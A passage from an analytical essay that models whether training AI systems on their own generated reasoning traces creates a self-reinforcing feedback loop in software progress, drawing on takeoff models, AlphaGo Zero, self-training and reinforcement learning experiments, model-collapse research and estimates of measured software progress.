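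With κ = 0.3, d = ν = φ = 0.5 and μ = 0, this adds 0.15. The gain remains even if θ = 0, since it comes from generating traces with less compute, not from a model that writes better traces. But it needs both software research and data to work, while the loop from θ needs no software research.

### Making the data afresh for each model

In the equation for the data stock, old traces remain useful for years. Often they do not, since a developer may discard the previous model's traces and generate a new set. The data then depends on the current model alone. With generation compute fixed, the three equations become

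$$D = C^{\theta}, \qquad C = A^{a}D^{d}, \qquad \dot{A} = A^{\phi}C^{\kappa}$$

Substituting the first into the second gives $C = A^{a}C^{\theta d}$, and solving for capability gives

$$C = A^{a/(1-\theta d)}$$

Data that is made afresh therefore increases the effect of software on capability. If θd is 0.45, a small improvement in software raises capability about 1.8 times as much as it would with unchanged data. The total elasticity of software progress with respect to software is then

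$$\phi + \frac{\kappa a}{1-\theta d}$$

This exceeds one exactly when

$$\frac{\kappa a}{1-\phi} + \theta d > 1$$

which is the condition for the data stock with μ at zero. Accumulation is therefore not what creates the loop, because a developer that throws away every old trace has the same threshold as one that keeps them all and finds new ones no harder to add. The threshold is also the same if traces go out of date at a constant rate. If a large stock makes useful additions harder to find, so that μ is positive, keeping the traces makes the condition harder to meet than with fresh data. In practice, a developer would presumably keep old traces only if they helped.

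The timing in this version is less realistic because the new model and its training data determine each other at the same moment. In practice, a developer needs an existing model to write the traces, then time to check them, train on them and test the result. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken to complete such a loop the generation time. He shows that growth cannot go to infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

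We can therefore tell from the exponents that growth accelerates, but not that it is explosive in this strict sense. Ord also shows that the result depends on the choice of power functions. In power-law equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. If software instead progresses at the rate A log A, its growth is doubly exponential, which is faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

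Takeoff models can allow for the delay. Forethought ran a version of its simulation in which developers have to retrain each generation from scratch and use part of their software gains to shorten the training runs, and its main conclusions held. In a takeoff model that includes generated data, developers would also need to shorten the time spent generating and checking traces. Some checks, such as running long programs or physical experiments, may not get faster as AI improves.

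### How strong the data loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues give a rough figure of 9% for the research boost per index point, below the required 15%. They take the return to research as 1 and the slope of capability against software as 6.5 index points, which puts the core feedback loop near 0.59 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5). If their capability measure and estimates applied unchanged to the equations here, the data loop would have to be at least 0.41 for the two to sum to 1. This also assumes that their figures exclude the benefit of generated data, which would otherwise be counted twice.

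The table tries several invented values for the data loop.

| θ | d | μ | Data loop | Total with a core loop of 0.59 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | Fades |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | Fades |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.04 | Accelerates |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.89 | Fades |

In the third row, a model that is 1% more capable has to add 0.9% more quality-weighted data per year with the same chips. That is demanding, and a moderate difficulty in adding new data, as in the last row, still brings the total back below one. If the core loop were actually half as strong, at about 0.29, the data loop would have to reach 0.71 to bring the total to one.

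A total just above one would accelerate progress only gradually. With fresh data for each model and φ at 0.5, each doubling of software takes 15% longer than the last if there is no data loop. A data loop of 0.20 reduces that to about 10%. With a data loop of 0.45, each doubling takes 2.5% less time than the last, so software would have to improve by about eight orders of magnitude before the doubling time halved. The exponents would have to stay constant over that whole range, and Forethought's lower estimate of the ceiling on software is only six orders of magnitude above the starting point.

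Delays could make the effect even smaller. In Burtsev's equations, once the development cycle is the main constraint, a small lead over the path that progress would otherwise have taken grows at a yearly rate of at most ln(R)/τ. Here R is the reproduction number and τ is the cycle length in years. With R at 1.04 and a six-month cycle, the lead grows by about 8% a year and takes almost nine years to double. Measurements of progress might not show for years that the threshold had been crossed.

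Burtsev adds that a system's reproduction number can fall back below one if progress gets harder faster than the feedback strengthens. In one of his examples, difficulty doubles by the time capability is halfway to the limit of the current approach. At the same feedback strength, a reproduction number that started at 1.5 would then be 0.75.

The product θd matters more than θ or d separately, because rescaling capability changes each of them but not their product. If the new scale counts every 1% gain as 2%, θ halves and d doubles. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about the elasticities in the core loop.

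A developer could estimate the product θd directly. It would give two models of different ability the same problems and the same compute for generating traces, filter the traces in the same way, and train identical students on the two datasets. If the generators differ by ten points on a capability index and the students by two, θd is about 0.2. The students should be comparable to the developer's next frontier model, since data that helps a small student may do nothing for a stronger one. The generators should differ in little except ability. In the teacher comparison by Guha and colleagues, QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1 despite lower scores on several benchmarks. This would give a negative θd if the teachers differed only in ability.

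### A test for any takeoff model

A term for generated data adds a feedback loop if slightly improving the current AI model or its software makes an hour of trace generation do more for the next model. This has to be true with every outside input held fixed, including human labour, revenue, total compute and the chips used to generate traces.

If a better AI model produces no more or better training data from the same inference compute, the term adds no feedback loop. It either renames compute that the takeoff model already contains or provides a one-time gain. If the better model does produce more or better data, and that data makes the next model more capable, there is a loop. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, divided by 1 − φ if it passes through software and by 1 + μ if it passes through the data stock.

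In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a more capable AI model leads to more data only by increasing the revenue used to buy it. Keeping revenue fixed therefore rules out this economic loop.

A takeoff model can also include the effect without a variable for data. In the AI Futures Project's model, data improves in proportion to algorithms. In Forethought's model, data is part of software, so better AI already improves data through the software equation. A modeler who adds a separate data loop to that model must first remove data's contribution from the software exponents to avoid counting it twice.

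## What happens when the conversion is repeated

Training on filtered traces can improve a model, as the DeepSeek and OpenThoughts datasets show. The developer can then use the improved model to generate new traces, train on those, and repeat the process. How much this adds to a takeoff depends on whether the gains shrink, stay the same or grow with each round.

### The case for compounding

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that developers might improve language models rapidly by repeatedly using extra inference compute to get better answers (amplification) and then training a new model on those answers (distillation). He thinks each round could take much less time than the interval between major pre-training runs.

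The Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its neural network estimated which move a strong player would choose in a given position and who would win. In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself, using the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. The search found better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search found and the results of the games, and the improved network guided the next round of searches.

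Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which is more than 1,000 rounds of about 50 minutes each. Its rating was then 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Search was still adding over 2,000 points when progress stopped, but the network could no longer learn from it.

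Ord is unsure whether language models could improve as much. He says progress might plateau early, each round might take too long, too many rounds might be needed, or the obstacles might take years of engineering to overcome.

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such a loop in public data, in a study that gives his own view, not MIRI's. He concludes that the preconditions are clearly in place, though the data cannot show whether any developer has closed the loop. His main evidence, apart from falling costs, is that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Smaller models are cheaper to run and so better suited to generating traces.

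This is weak evidence, because any company with many users wants a model that is cheap to run. Shrinking the model might even make distillation harder. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size fail to learn rare, complex tasks however much data they get.

### The arithmetic of rounds

Suppose the first round improves a model by as much as 0.5 OOM of extra training compute would, and each later round gains 0.6 times as much as the one before. The gains are 0.5, 0.3, 0.18 and so on, and their sum approaches

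$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.6} = 1.25 \text{ OOM}$$

No matter how many rounds the developer runs, the model never performs better than it would have with about 18 times the original training compute. The developer gets 92% of this improvement after five rounds.

If every round instead gains 0.5 OOM and takes half a year, the equivalent training compute grows tenfold each year. This growth is exponential, so its rate is constant. The rate increases only if the gains grow or the rounds get shorter. The table gives some combinations, all starting with a gain of 0.5 OOM in half a year.

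| Each gain, relative to the last | Length of each round, relative to the last | After five rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.15 OOM in 2.5 years | Stops at 1.25 OOM |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 OOM in 2.5 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 1 | 3.05 OOM in 2.5 years | Accelerates |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 OOM in 1.7 years | Accelerates |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.15 OOM in just under a year | Speeds up, but stops at 1.25 OOM |

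In the last row, the rounds shorten faster than the gains shrink, so progress per month rises even though the total gain has the same limit as in the first row. An outside observer could mistake this rise for the start of a lasting acceleration.

These ratios depend on the exponents in the data equations. If the developer makes fresh data for every round and software stays the same, the ratio between one gain and the next is θd.

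A data loop with a ratio below one can therefore still matter. A data loop of 0.41 would tip a core feedback loop of 0.59 into acceleration. On its own, the same data loop would give gains of 0.5, 0.21 and 0.08 OOM in its first three rounds. Those gains make up 93% of its total, so an experimenter would probably report that it had levelled off.

A feedback loop can make a given capability arrive sooner even if the loop never amplifies itself. In one simulation by Burtsev, the reproduction number stays below one, but feedback still cuts the time to his threshold for human-level AI from 24 years to about 21. He chose the numbers for illustration.

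### When a model checks its own work

The simplest loop uses only the model itself. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models from several open families answer each problem 128 times and grade their own answers. They measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the full set. If 40% of a model's answers are right and 50% of the ones it accepts are right, the gap is ten points. Training on the accepted answers can raise the model's accuracy by roughly that much.

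The gap varies by task. On trivia it was below one point, presumably because a model that can't produce the correct answer can't identify it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model from 9% to 26%, but didn't help models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

The gap, measured as a share of the improvement still possible, grew with pre-training compute on school mathematics with some grading methods. That looks like a positive θ, since more capable models gained more from filtering. But Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their own accepted answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for every size. Part of the smaller models' first-round gain was only better formatting.

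Pre-training thus widened the gap, while self-training closed it. A modeler who estimates θ by comparing small models with large ones could badly overestimate the gain from repeating the conversion.

In most experiments from 2026, the gains also fade as rounds are repeated, though some methods delay this. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. With two older methods, accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because the model overfitted to easy problems. With a new method that collects more hard problems, accuracy kept rising through all five rounds, but by smaller and smaller amounts. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learned to rewrite proofs, for instance to make them shorter. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds added little or made the results worse. The paper attributes this to the model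 having already learned the most common and useful kinds of rewriting.

Some models are too weak to gain much from self-training. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested one form of it on logic puzzles. The score of a model with 1 billion parameters rose from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a model with 4 billion improved by 31% relative to its starting score. The paper suggests that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before its own judgments help more than their errors hurt. A single exponent θ would not represent this pattern, because the effect of capability could be close to zero below the threshold, strong just above it, and weak again once the model solves most of the problems.

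In the mathematical analysis in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a better model gets more of its answers through the filter, which gives it more data for the next round, but the improvement eventually saturates. One reason to expect this is that the acceptance rate p cannot exceed 1. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the same chips yield twice as many accepted traces. If p is already 0.9, the yield can rise by only 11% before every trace passes. By then the problems are too easy to be useful, as *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) notes.

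A developer therefore has to keep finding harder problems. *SWE-growth* (2026) tested how much a larger supply helps by training a software agent over repeated rounds on material derived from 101, 400 or 1,000 source tasks. With the larger sets, the agent kept improving for more rounds, but its best score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, rose only from 32.0% with 101 tasks to 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000. On TerminalBench, which tests a different kind of computer work, the largest set gave the lowest score, 16.1% compared with 17.5% for the smallest.

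The teacher in that experiment stayed the same. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a loop in which the teacher improves too, because its weights are a running average of the student's. A better teacher can write better problems, give more accurate guidance and catch more of its own mistakes. Each of these would raise θ, but gains could still shrink from round to round if the problems get harder faster than the teacher improves.

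### Reinforcement learning as many short rounds

A single reinforcement learning run repeats the conversion thousands of times. The grades usually come from an outside check, so training doesn't rely on the model to spot its own errors.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far this goes. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems for 100,000 chip-hours and tested it on 1,000 others. Its pass rate, P, followed an S-shaped curve:

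$$P = P_0 + \frac{P_{\max}-P_0}{1+(x_{1/2}/x)^{b}}$$

Here x is the compute used for reinforcement learning, $P_0$ is the starting pass rate and $P_{\max}$ is the ceiling. The run has made half of its possible gain when x reaches $x_{1/2}$, and b sets how steep the curve is. When b is one, the run makes 91% of its possible gain by ten times $x_{1/2}$ and 99% by a hundred times. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely.

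The ceiling for the best method tested was 0.61. Most changes to the method affected only how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few raised it. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model also did better, matching the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

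In a takeoff model, the arithmetic fix would count as software progress and the larger model as more training compute, and neither came from the traces. Khatri and colleagues held the model and the set of problems fixed, so the experiment does not show what happens when the trained model supplies data for a successor. Some levelling off was also inevitable, because a pass rate can't exceed one.

### Whether reinforcement learning reaches new problems

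A loop could keep going if each trained model solved problems its predecessor never could. To test this, researchers give a model k attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once, a measure called pass@k.

Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt per problem but lower it with many. Suppose training raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.01 to zero on another. With one attempt at each problem, average success rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts, it falls from 86% to 50%, because the model had a 72% chance of solving the second problem before training and has none afterward.

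Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also read the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems they solved and found that most successes were not lucky guesses.

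In their tests, distillation did extend a model's range. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. But R1 is far larger, so the result does not show that a model can extend its range by learning from its own amplified answers.

Later work reports exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. As before, training usually improved results with one attempt and worsened them with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training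 can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model if the problems come in a suitable order.

Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies that the models used before and after training. The trained model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2, but 13% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts. The base model may have used those strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts. Their theory does not depend on new strategies, because reinforcement learning changes how often a model chooses each strategy, and this alone can increase or reduce the number of problems it solves within a given number of attempts.

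For generating data, it hardly matters whether a strategy is new or was previously extremely rare. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, a developer needs about a hundred attempts per correct trace instead of a million, which can make the traces practical to generate. On BoxNet, 1,024 attempts per problem produced at least one correct trace for 50% more problems after training than before, so θ was probably positive there. Where training reduced the number of problems solved in 1,024 attempts, the next round would have lost some of the hardest and most useful problems.

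### Generated data without human data

Repeated training can also make models worse, which researchers call model collapse. Sampling alone can start it. If one document in a thousand covers a rare subject, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained on a sample without the subject doesn't learn it, so it can't include the subject in the next model's training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists limits on what the model can represent and imperfections in training as two further sources of error. It concludes that collapse is inevitable if developers use no real data.

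Adding human data in each round restores the rare subjects, but how much a developer needs is less clear. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites studies in which collapse depends on the share of human data retained and on how the rest was generated. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors still accumulated in diffusion models, the type often used to generate images, when only 10% of each round's data was fresh and real. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which even 0.1% synthetic data stops a model from improving as its dataset grows.

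Taken literally, that last result conflicts with DeepSeek's and OpenThoughts' success in training on model-written traces, probably because most collapse research is on models that copy a distribution of data without filtering it. When a program checks the answers, each round adds information about which ones are right. But a filter can't restore a solution that the model no longer produces. The fall in pass@k after repeated training could be a mild form of the same loss, with average accuracy rising while rare correct answers disappear.

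A developer can limit the damage by keeping old traces and human text, and by restarting each round from the same base model. Continuing from the previous round's weights lets errors build up in the model as well as in the data. *SIGMA* (2026) compares the two approaches. These precautions take extra compute but may be worth it for a developer that wants more than two or three rounds.

### Past the best human data

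Much of the improvement in training data so far has come from people. Developers filter human text, pay experts for worked examples, and build training environments from existing software. This source of improvement runs out once models are better than the best experts. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson expects AI systems to keep making better data after that, for example by thinking longer about each demonstration, but he expects the same improvement to take more effort.

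Davidson argues that the lack of better human data would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. It makes each step past human level harder by about the same amount, so if each step would have taken less time than the last with better data, it still would without it. He would be surprised if the slowdowns he considers more than doubled the length of a software-driven takeoff.

The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same. The table is based on the assumption that, without the handicap, each step takes 10% less time than the one before.

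| Step | No handicap | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap grows by 20% at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 14.4 months |
| 2 | 10.8 months | 16.2 months | 15.6 months |
| 3 | 9.7 months | 14.6 months | 16.8 months |
| 4 | 8.7 months | 13.1 months | 18.1 months |

A constant handicap multiplies the yearly addition to the data stock by a factor h below one, which does not affect whether growth accelerates. But if the handicap grows with capability, so that h is $C^{-\delta}$, the exponent on capability falls from θ to θ − δ. In the earlier example, where θ is 0.9, d is 0.5 and the two loops add up to 1.04, growth stops accelerating once δ passes about 0.08. At that value, each doubling of capability reduces the data from the same chips by a little over 5%. The limit on δ is this low because the example starts only just above the threshold, and a stronger core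 feedback loop would allow a larger δ.

Whether the handicap grows probably depends on how developers check the data. A program that checks formal proofs works equally well however capable the prover is, but a grader of fixed ability works less well as the generator improves. When Song and colleagues used stronger generators with the same grader, the gap narrowed, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. If that continues above human level, θ will fall wherever the check relies on human judgment or an unchanging model.

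Davidson replies in part that it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, and that experts already build environments that produce data above the human level. He also points out that data quality in many fields has already been getting close to that level. If software progress hasn't slowed in those fields, the handicap is probably small.

Davidson also describes how new techniques could require more compute for training data. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI systems invent its successor, the only writing about it will be a few papers by the inventors, which won't be enough for models that need so many examples. A developer could generate a large and varied set of examples, but this would take considerable compute. Davidson expects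 this to slow progress until models learn as efficiently as people do, but not to stop progress from accelerating afterwards.

### Tacit knowledge and expert-built environments

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes two people who see a harder problem. They spoke before Davidson's essay came out, so they were not responding to it.

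Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, says AI research involves many skills that people learn only through experience, such as choosing experiments and running huge clusters of chips. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. More efficient learning does not help if the data does not exist. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use the material. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

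Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. He says the work depends heavily on scarce experts. For example, to train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few of them. He warns that companies that hurry will "just produce slop", though he accepts that this could change. His company sells this expertise, so he has an interest in its scarcity, but he also sees the shortage firsthand.

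McIntyre's point is the more serious one for a data loop. If every good environment needs several hours of an expert's time and the number of experts is fixed, a better generator soon adds nothing, and θ falls towards zero. Burtsev includes a variable for the fraction of a potential gain that gets through review, testing and deployment into the next system. The reproduction number R is proportional to this fraction, so if R is 1.2 when 60% of the gain gets through, it drops to 0.6 when overloaded reviewers let through only 30%.

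On the other hand, a developer automating its own research can see exactly where its models fail. Davidson expects AI systems to write tests and demonstrations for those weaknesses, with human experts helping until they are no longer needed. He is less confident about the period before AI matches human researchers, and accepts that missing data on research skills could significantly delay that point, especially if training on one skill does little to improve others. So even if Davidson is right about how a takeoff proceeds, Reed may be right about when it starts.

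### How the length of a cycle limits amplification

If the loop does amplify itself, Burtsev's limit of ln(R)/τ still applies to its speed. He derives it by following a small lead, ξ, which helps research only after the delay τ. In slightly rearranged form, his equation is

$$\dot{\xi}(t) = s\left[R\,\xi(t-\tau) - \xi(t)\right]$$

Here s is the rate at which the lead would fade without feedback, because further progress gets harder. It rises with the pace of research. If the lead grows at a steady rate λ, it was smaller by a factor of $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ one delay ago. Substituting this and dividing by s gives

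$$1 + \frac{\lambda}{s} = R\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

As research speeds up, s becomes very large and λ/s approaches zero, leaving $e^{\lambda\tau} = R$, which gives the limit on λ. The limit exists because a lead can't grow by more than a factor of R in each cycle. Burtsev's reference value for τ is half a year. If R is 1.2, the limit is about 0.36 a year, so the lead grows by at most 44% a year (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44) and takes at least 1.9 years to double.

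Speeding up research soon adds little. With the same R and τ, λ rises from 0.13 to 0.30 as s goes from 1 to 10 per year, but reaches only 0.36, essentially its limit, when s is 100. Cutting the cycle to one month would let the lead grow up to ninefold in a year.

AlphaGo Zero's rounds took about 50 minutes each, roughly 1/5,000 of Burtsev's half-year cycle. They could be that short partly because each round started from the previous round's network. A reinforcement learning run on a language model also has short rounds, but its gains shrink as it approaches the ceiling for that model and set of problems. Starting again with a new base model, harder problems or fresh recordings of experts takes much longer.

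## Whether measured software progress already includes the loop

Modelers take most of a takeoff model's numerical values from the record of past AI progress. In the later years of that record, developers were already training on generated data. If the measured rate of software progress includes the benefit of that data, a model that uses that rate and adds a separate data loop counts the same gains twice.

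### What a measurement of software progress includes

Researchers can't observe software progress directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually infer it the way economists infer productivity growth. They estimate how much the extra training compute should have raised capability, and attribute the rest of the actual rise to software. If a new model matches last year's with a third of the training compute, software has improved threefold.

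Savings from better data, including generated traces, count as software progress in this method. If the analyst leaves the compute used to generate the traces out of the training total, gains from extra chips can also look like software progress.

Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks it's quite plausible that a large fraction of measured software progress comes from better data. He extrapolates that progress in his forecasts, and he says his forecasts have been too aggressive if data becomes much harder to improve once a takeoff starts. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is data progress.

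How much generated data a measurement can include depends on its date and the stages of training it covers. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for pre-training falls threefold a year. That estimate dates from early 2024, before OpenAI announced o1, so it can include hardly any benefit from reasoning traces. For all stages of training together, they cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Both cover post-training, where developers use most of their traces.

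The gap between estimates of pre-training progress and estimates of progress across all stages gives a crude range for the contribution of generated data. Yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add and can be divided into shares. If generated data explained the whole gap, it would account for 12% of log growth if all-stage progress were 3.5-fold a year, and 52% if it were tenfold. The true share could lie outside this range, because the studies use different methods and periods, and better training methods must explain some of the difference.

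### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

The rough test for self-sustaining acceleration by Cunningham and colleagues multiplies three numbers:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the yearly growth rates of software and of research effort. The other two factors are the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability and the elasticity of capability with respect to software.

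In the Jones law, software A grows at the rate $R^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$, where R is research input. If that rate has been steady, growth in R must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of progress, so $\lambda g_R = (1-\phi)g_A$. The return to research, λ/(1 − φ), therefore equals the ratio of software growth to research growth, $g_A/g_R$, and a modeler can calculate it from those growth rates without knowing λ or φ separately.

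For $g_A$, Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold yearly improvement in pre-training. For $g_R$, they would ideally use a spending-weighted average of the growth in staff, experiment compute and research inference compute, but they don't know the weights. Staff at leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort also grows threefold a year, which makes the return to research 1.

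The elasticity of capability comes from a regression of the Epoch Capabilities Index on the logarithm of training compute, which gives a slope of about 6.5. This assumes that better software helps as much as a proportional increase in compute. With a return of 1 and a slope of 6.5, the product exceeds one if each index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

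To estimate the actual boost, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not convincingly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold boost, which over 16 points works out to 9% per point. The comparison is not quite consistent, because the 16-point gap is measured to Opus 4.8 but the fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

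A lower estimate of the boost would make the core feedback loop much weaker. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is a gain of only 2–4% per point, which would make the core feedback loop 0.14–0.28 instead of 0.59. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs compute.

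The boost per point is probably rising, though, in which case an average since early 2025 would understate its current value. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR note about the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote it, call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

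The result is also very sensitive to the estimate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough for acceleration. But a modeler who uses a 2026 figure for software should also use a 2026 figure for research effort, which has probably grown faster since coding agents became widespread. That faster growth would lower the return.

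### Removing the data from the measurement

If a third of the log growth in measured software came from generated data (an invented share, used for illustration), a threefold yearly improvement would be the product of a factor of about 1.44 from data and 2.1 from everything else. With research effort still growing threefold, the return to research would fall from 1 to 0.67, and the core feedback loop from 0.59 to 0.39. Each index point would then have to raise research effort by 23% for the core loop to sustain acceleration alone.

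A modeler who skips this correction can get the forecast wrong. Adding a data loop of 0.45 to the uncorrected core loop gives a total of 1.04, so growth accelerates. With the corrected core loop, the total is 0.84 and growth fades.

The correction can matter even in a model without a data loop, because the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds total compute fixed. If data improved mainly because developers used more chips to generate it each year, that progress would stop once the number of chips stopped growing, but a model calibrated on total measured progress would still project it forward as software progress. If data improved because researchers found better ways to generate and filter traces, the gain belongs with other research and can reasonably stay in A. Only gains from using better models to generate the data belong in the data loop.

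Removing data from A means that a modeler has to re-estimate the other inputs too:

- **Research effort.** Some staff and compute worked on data. If data work took 20% of research spending and grew fivefold a year, the remaining effort grew about 2.6-fold. The return to research would be 0.75 instead of 0.67, and the core loop 0.44.
- **The slope of 6.5.** Models with more training compute may also have had better data. A regression across models would then attribute some of the benefit of data to compute, and the slope would be too steep.
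- **The 9% boost.** The engineers' fourfold figure covers all their work, including any on data. The core loop needs the boost to research on training methods alone.

The data loop itself can't take just any value, because it has to be consistent with the growth removed from A. In the earlier equation for the data stock, let generation compute grow at a steady rate $g_G$. The contribution of data to capability growth is then

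$$d\,g_D = \frac{\theta d}{1+\mu}\,g_C + \frac{\eta d}{1+\mu}\,g_G$$

The coefficient on $g_C$ is the strength of the data loop. The other term is the effect of using more chips, which isn't negative, so the loop's strength is at most the share of capability growth that comes from generated data.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If it grows fourfold and software threefold, a slope of 6.5 implies that capability rises by about 16 index points a year. In the example, generated data supplies 2.4 of those points. If all 2.4 points came from better generators, the strength of the data loop would be 2.4/16, or 0.15. The loop would be weaker if some of them came from more chips or human effort.

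| Yearly growth in measured software | Share from generated data | Core feedback loop | Largest possible data loop | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | None | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 3× | One third | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 10× | None | 1.23 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 10× | One third | 0.82 | 0.21 | 1.03 |

With threefold growth, the total stays below one whatever share of progress is attributed to generated data, because a larger share weakens the core loop by more than it can strengthen the data loop. The earlier example, in which a data loop of 0.45 raised the total above one, is therefore hard to reconcile with the calibration it used.

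If growth is tenfold and a third of it comes from data, the total lies between 0.82 and 1.03. It is near the bottom of that range if developers got better data mainly by using more chips, and near the top if they got it from better generators. The forecast in this case depends on how developers got better data, which the measured total doesn't show.

The limit on the data loop assumes steady growth. While developers are scaling up a new use of generated data, the stock of that data may grow faster each year, which could push the loop past the limit. This may well be true of the first years of reasoning models.

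Measured software progress may also include gains that depend on larger training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better software (A) stops helping once it exceeds training compute (T). Davidson suggests in his Forethought essay that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve the return to research and reduce a core loop of 0.59 to 0.29 before any correction for data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the effect might be temporary, because researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, and could look for others if that growth stopped.

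### What is known about spending

Spending on generated data might show how important it has been, but no developer of leading models publishes this figure. The closest evidence is Denain and Wu's estimate of how much research and development (R&D) compute spending goes to final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
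| MiniMax | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 – H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the two Chinese companies come from their stock-market filings. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for models released about a quarter later, since a company pays for training before it releases a model.

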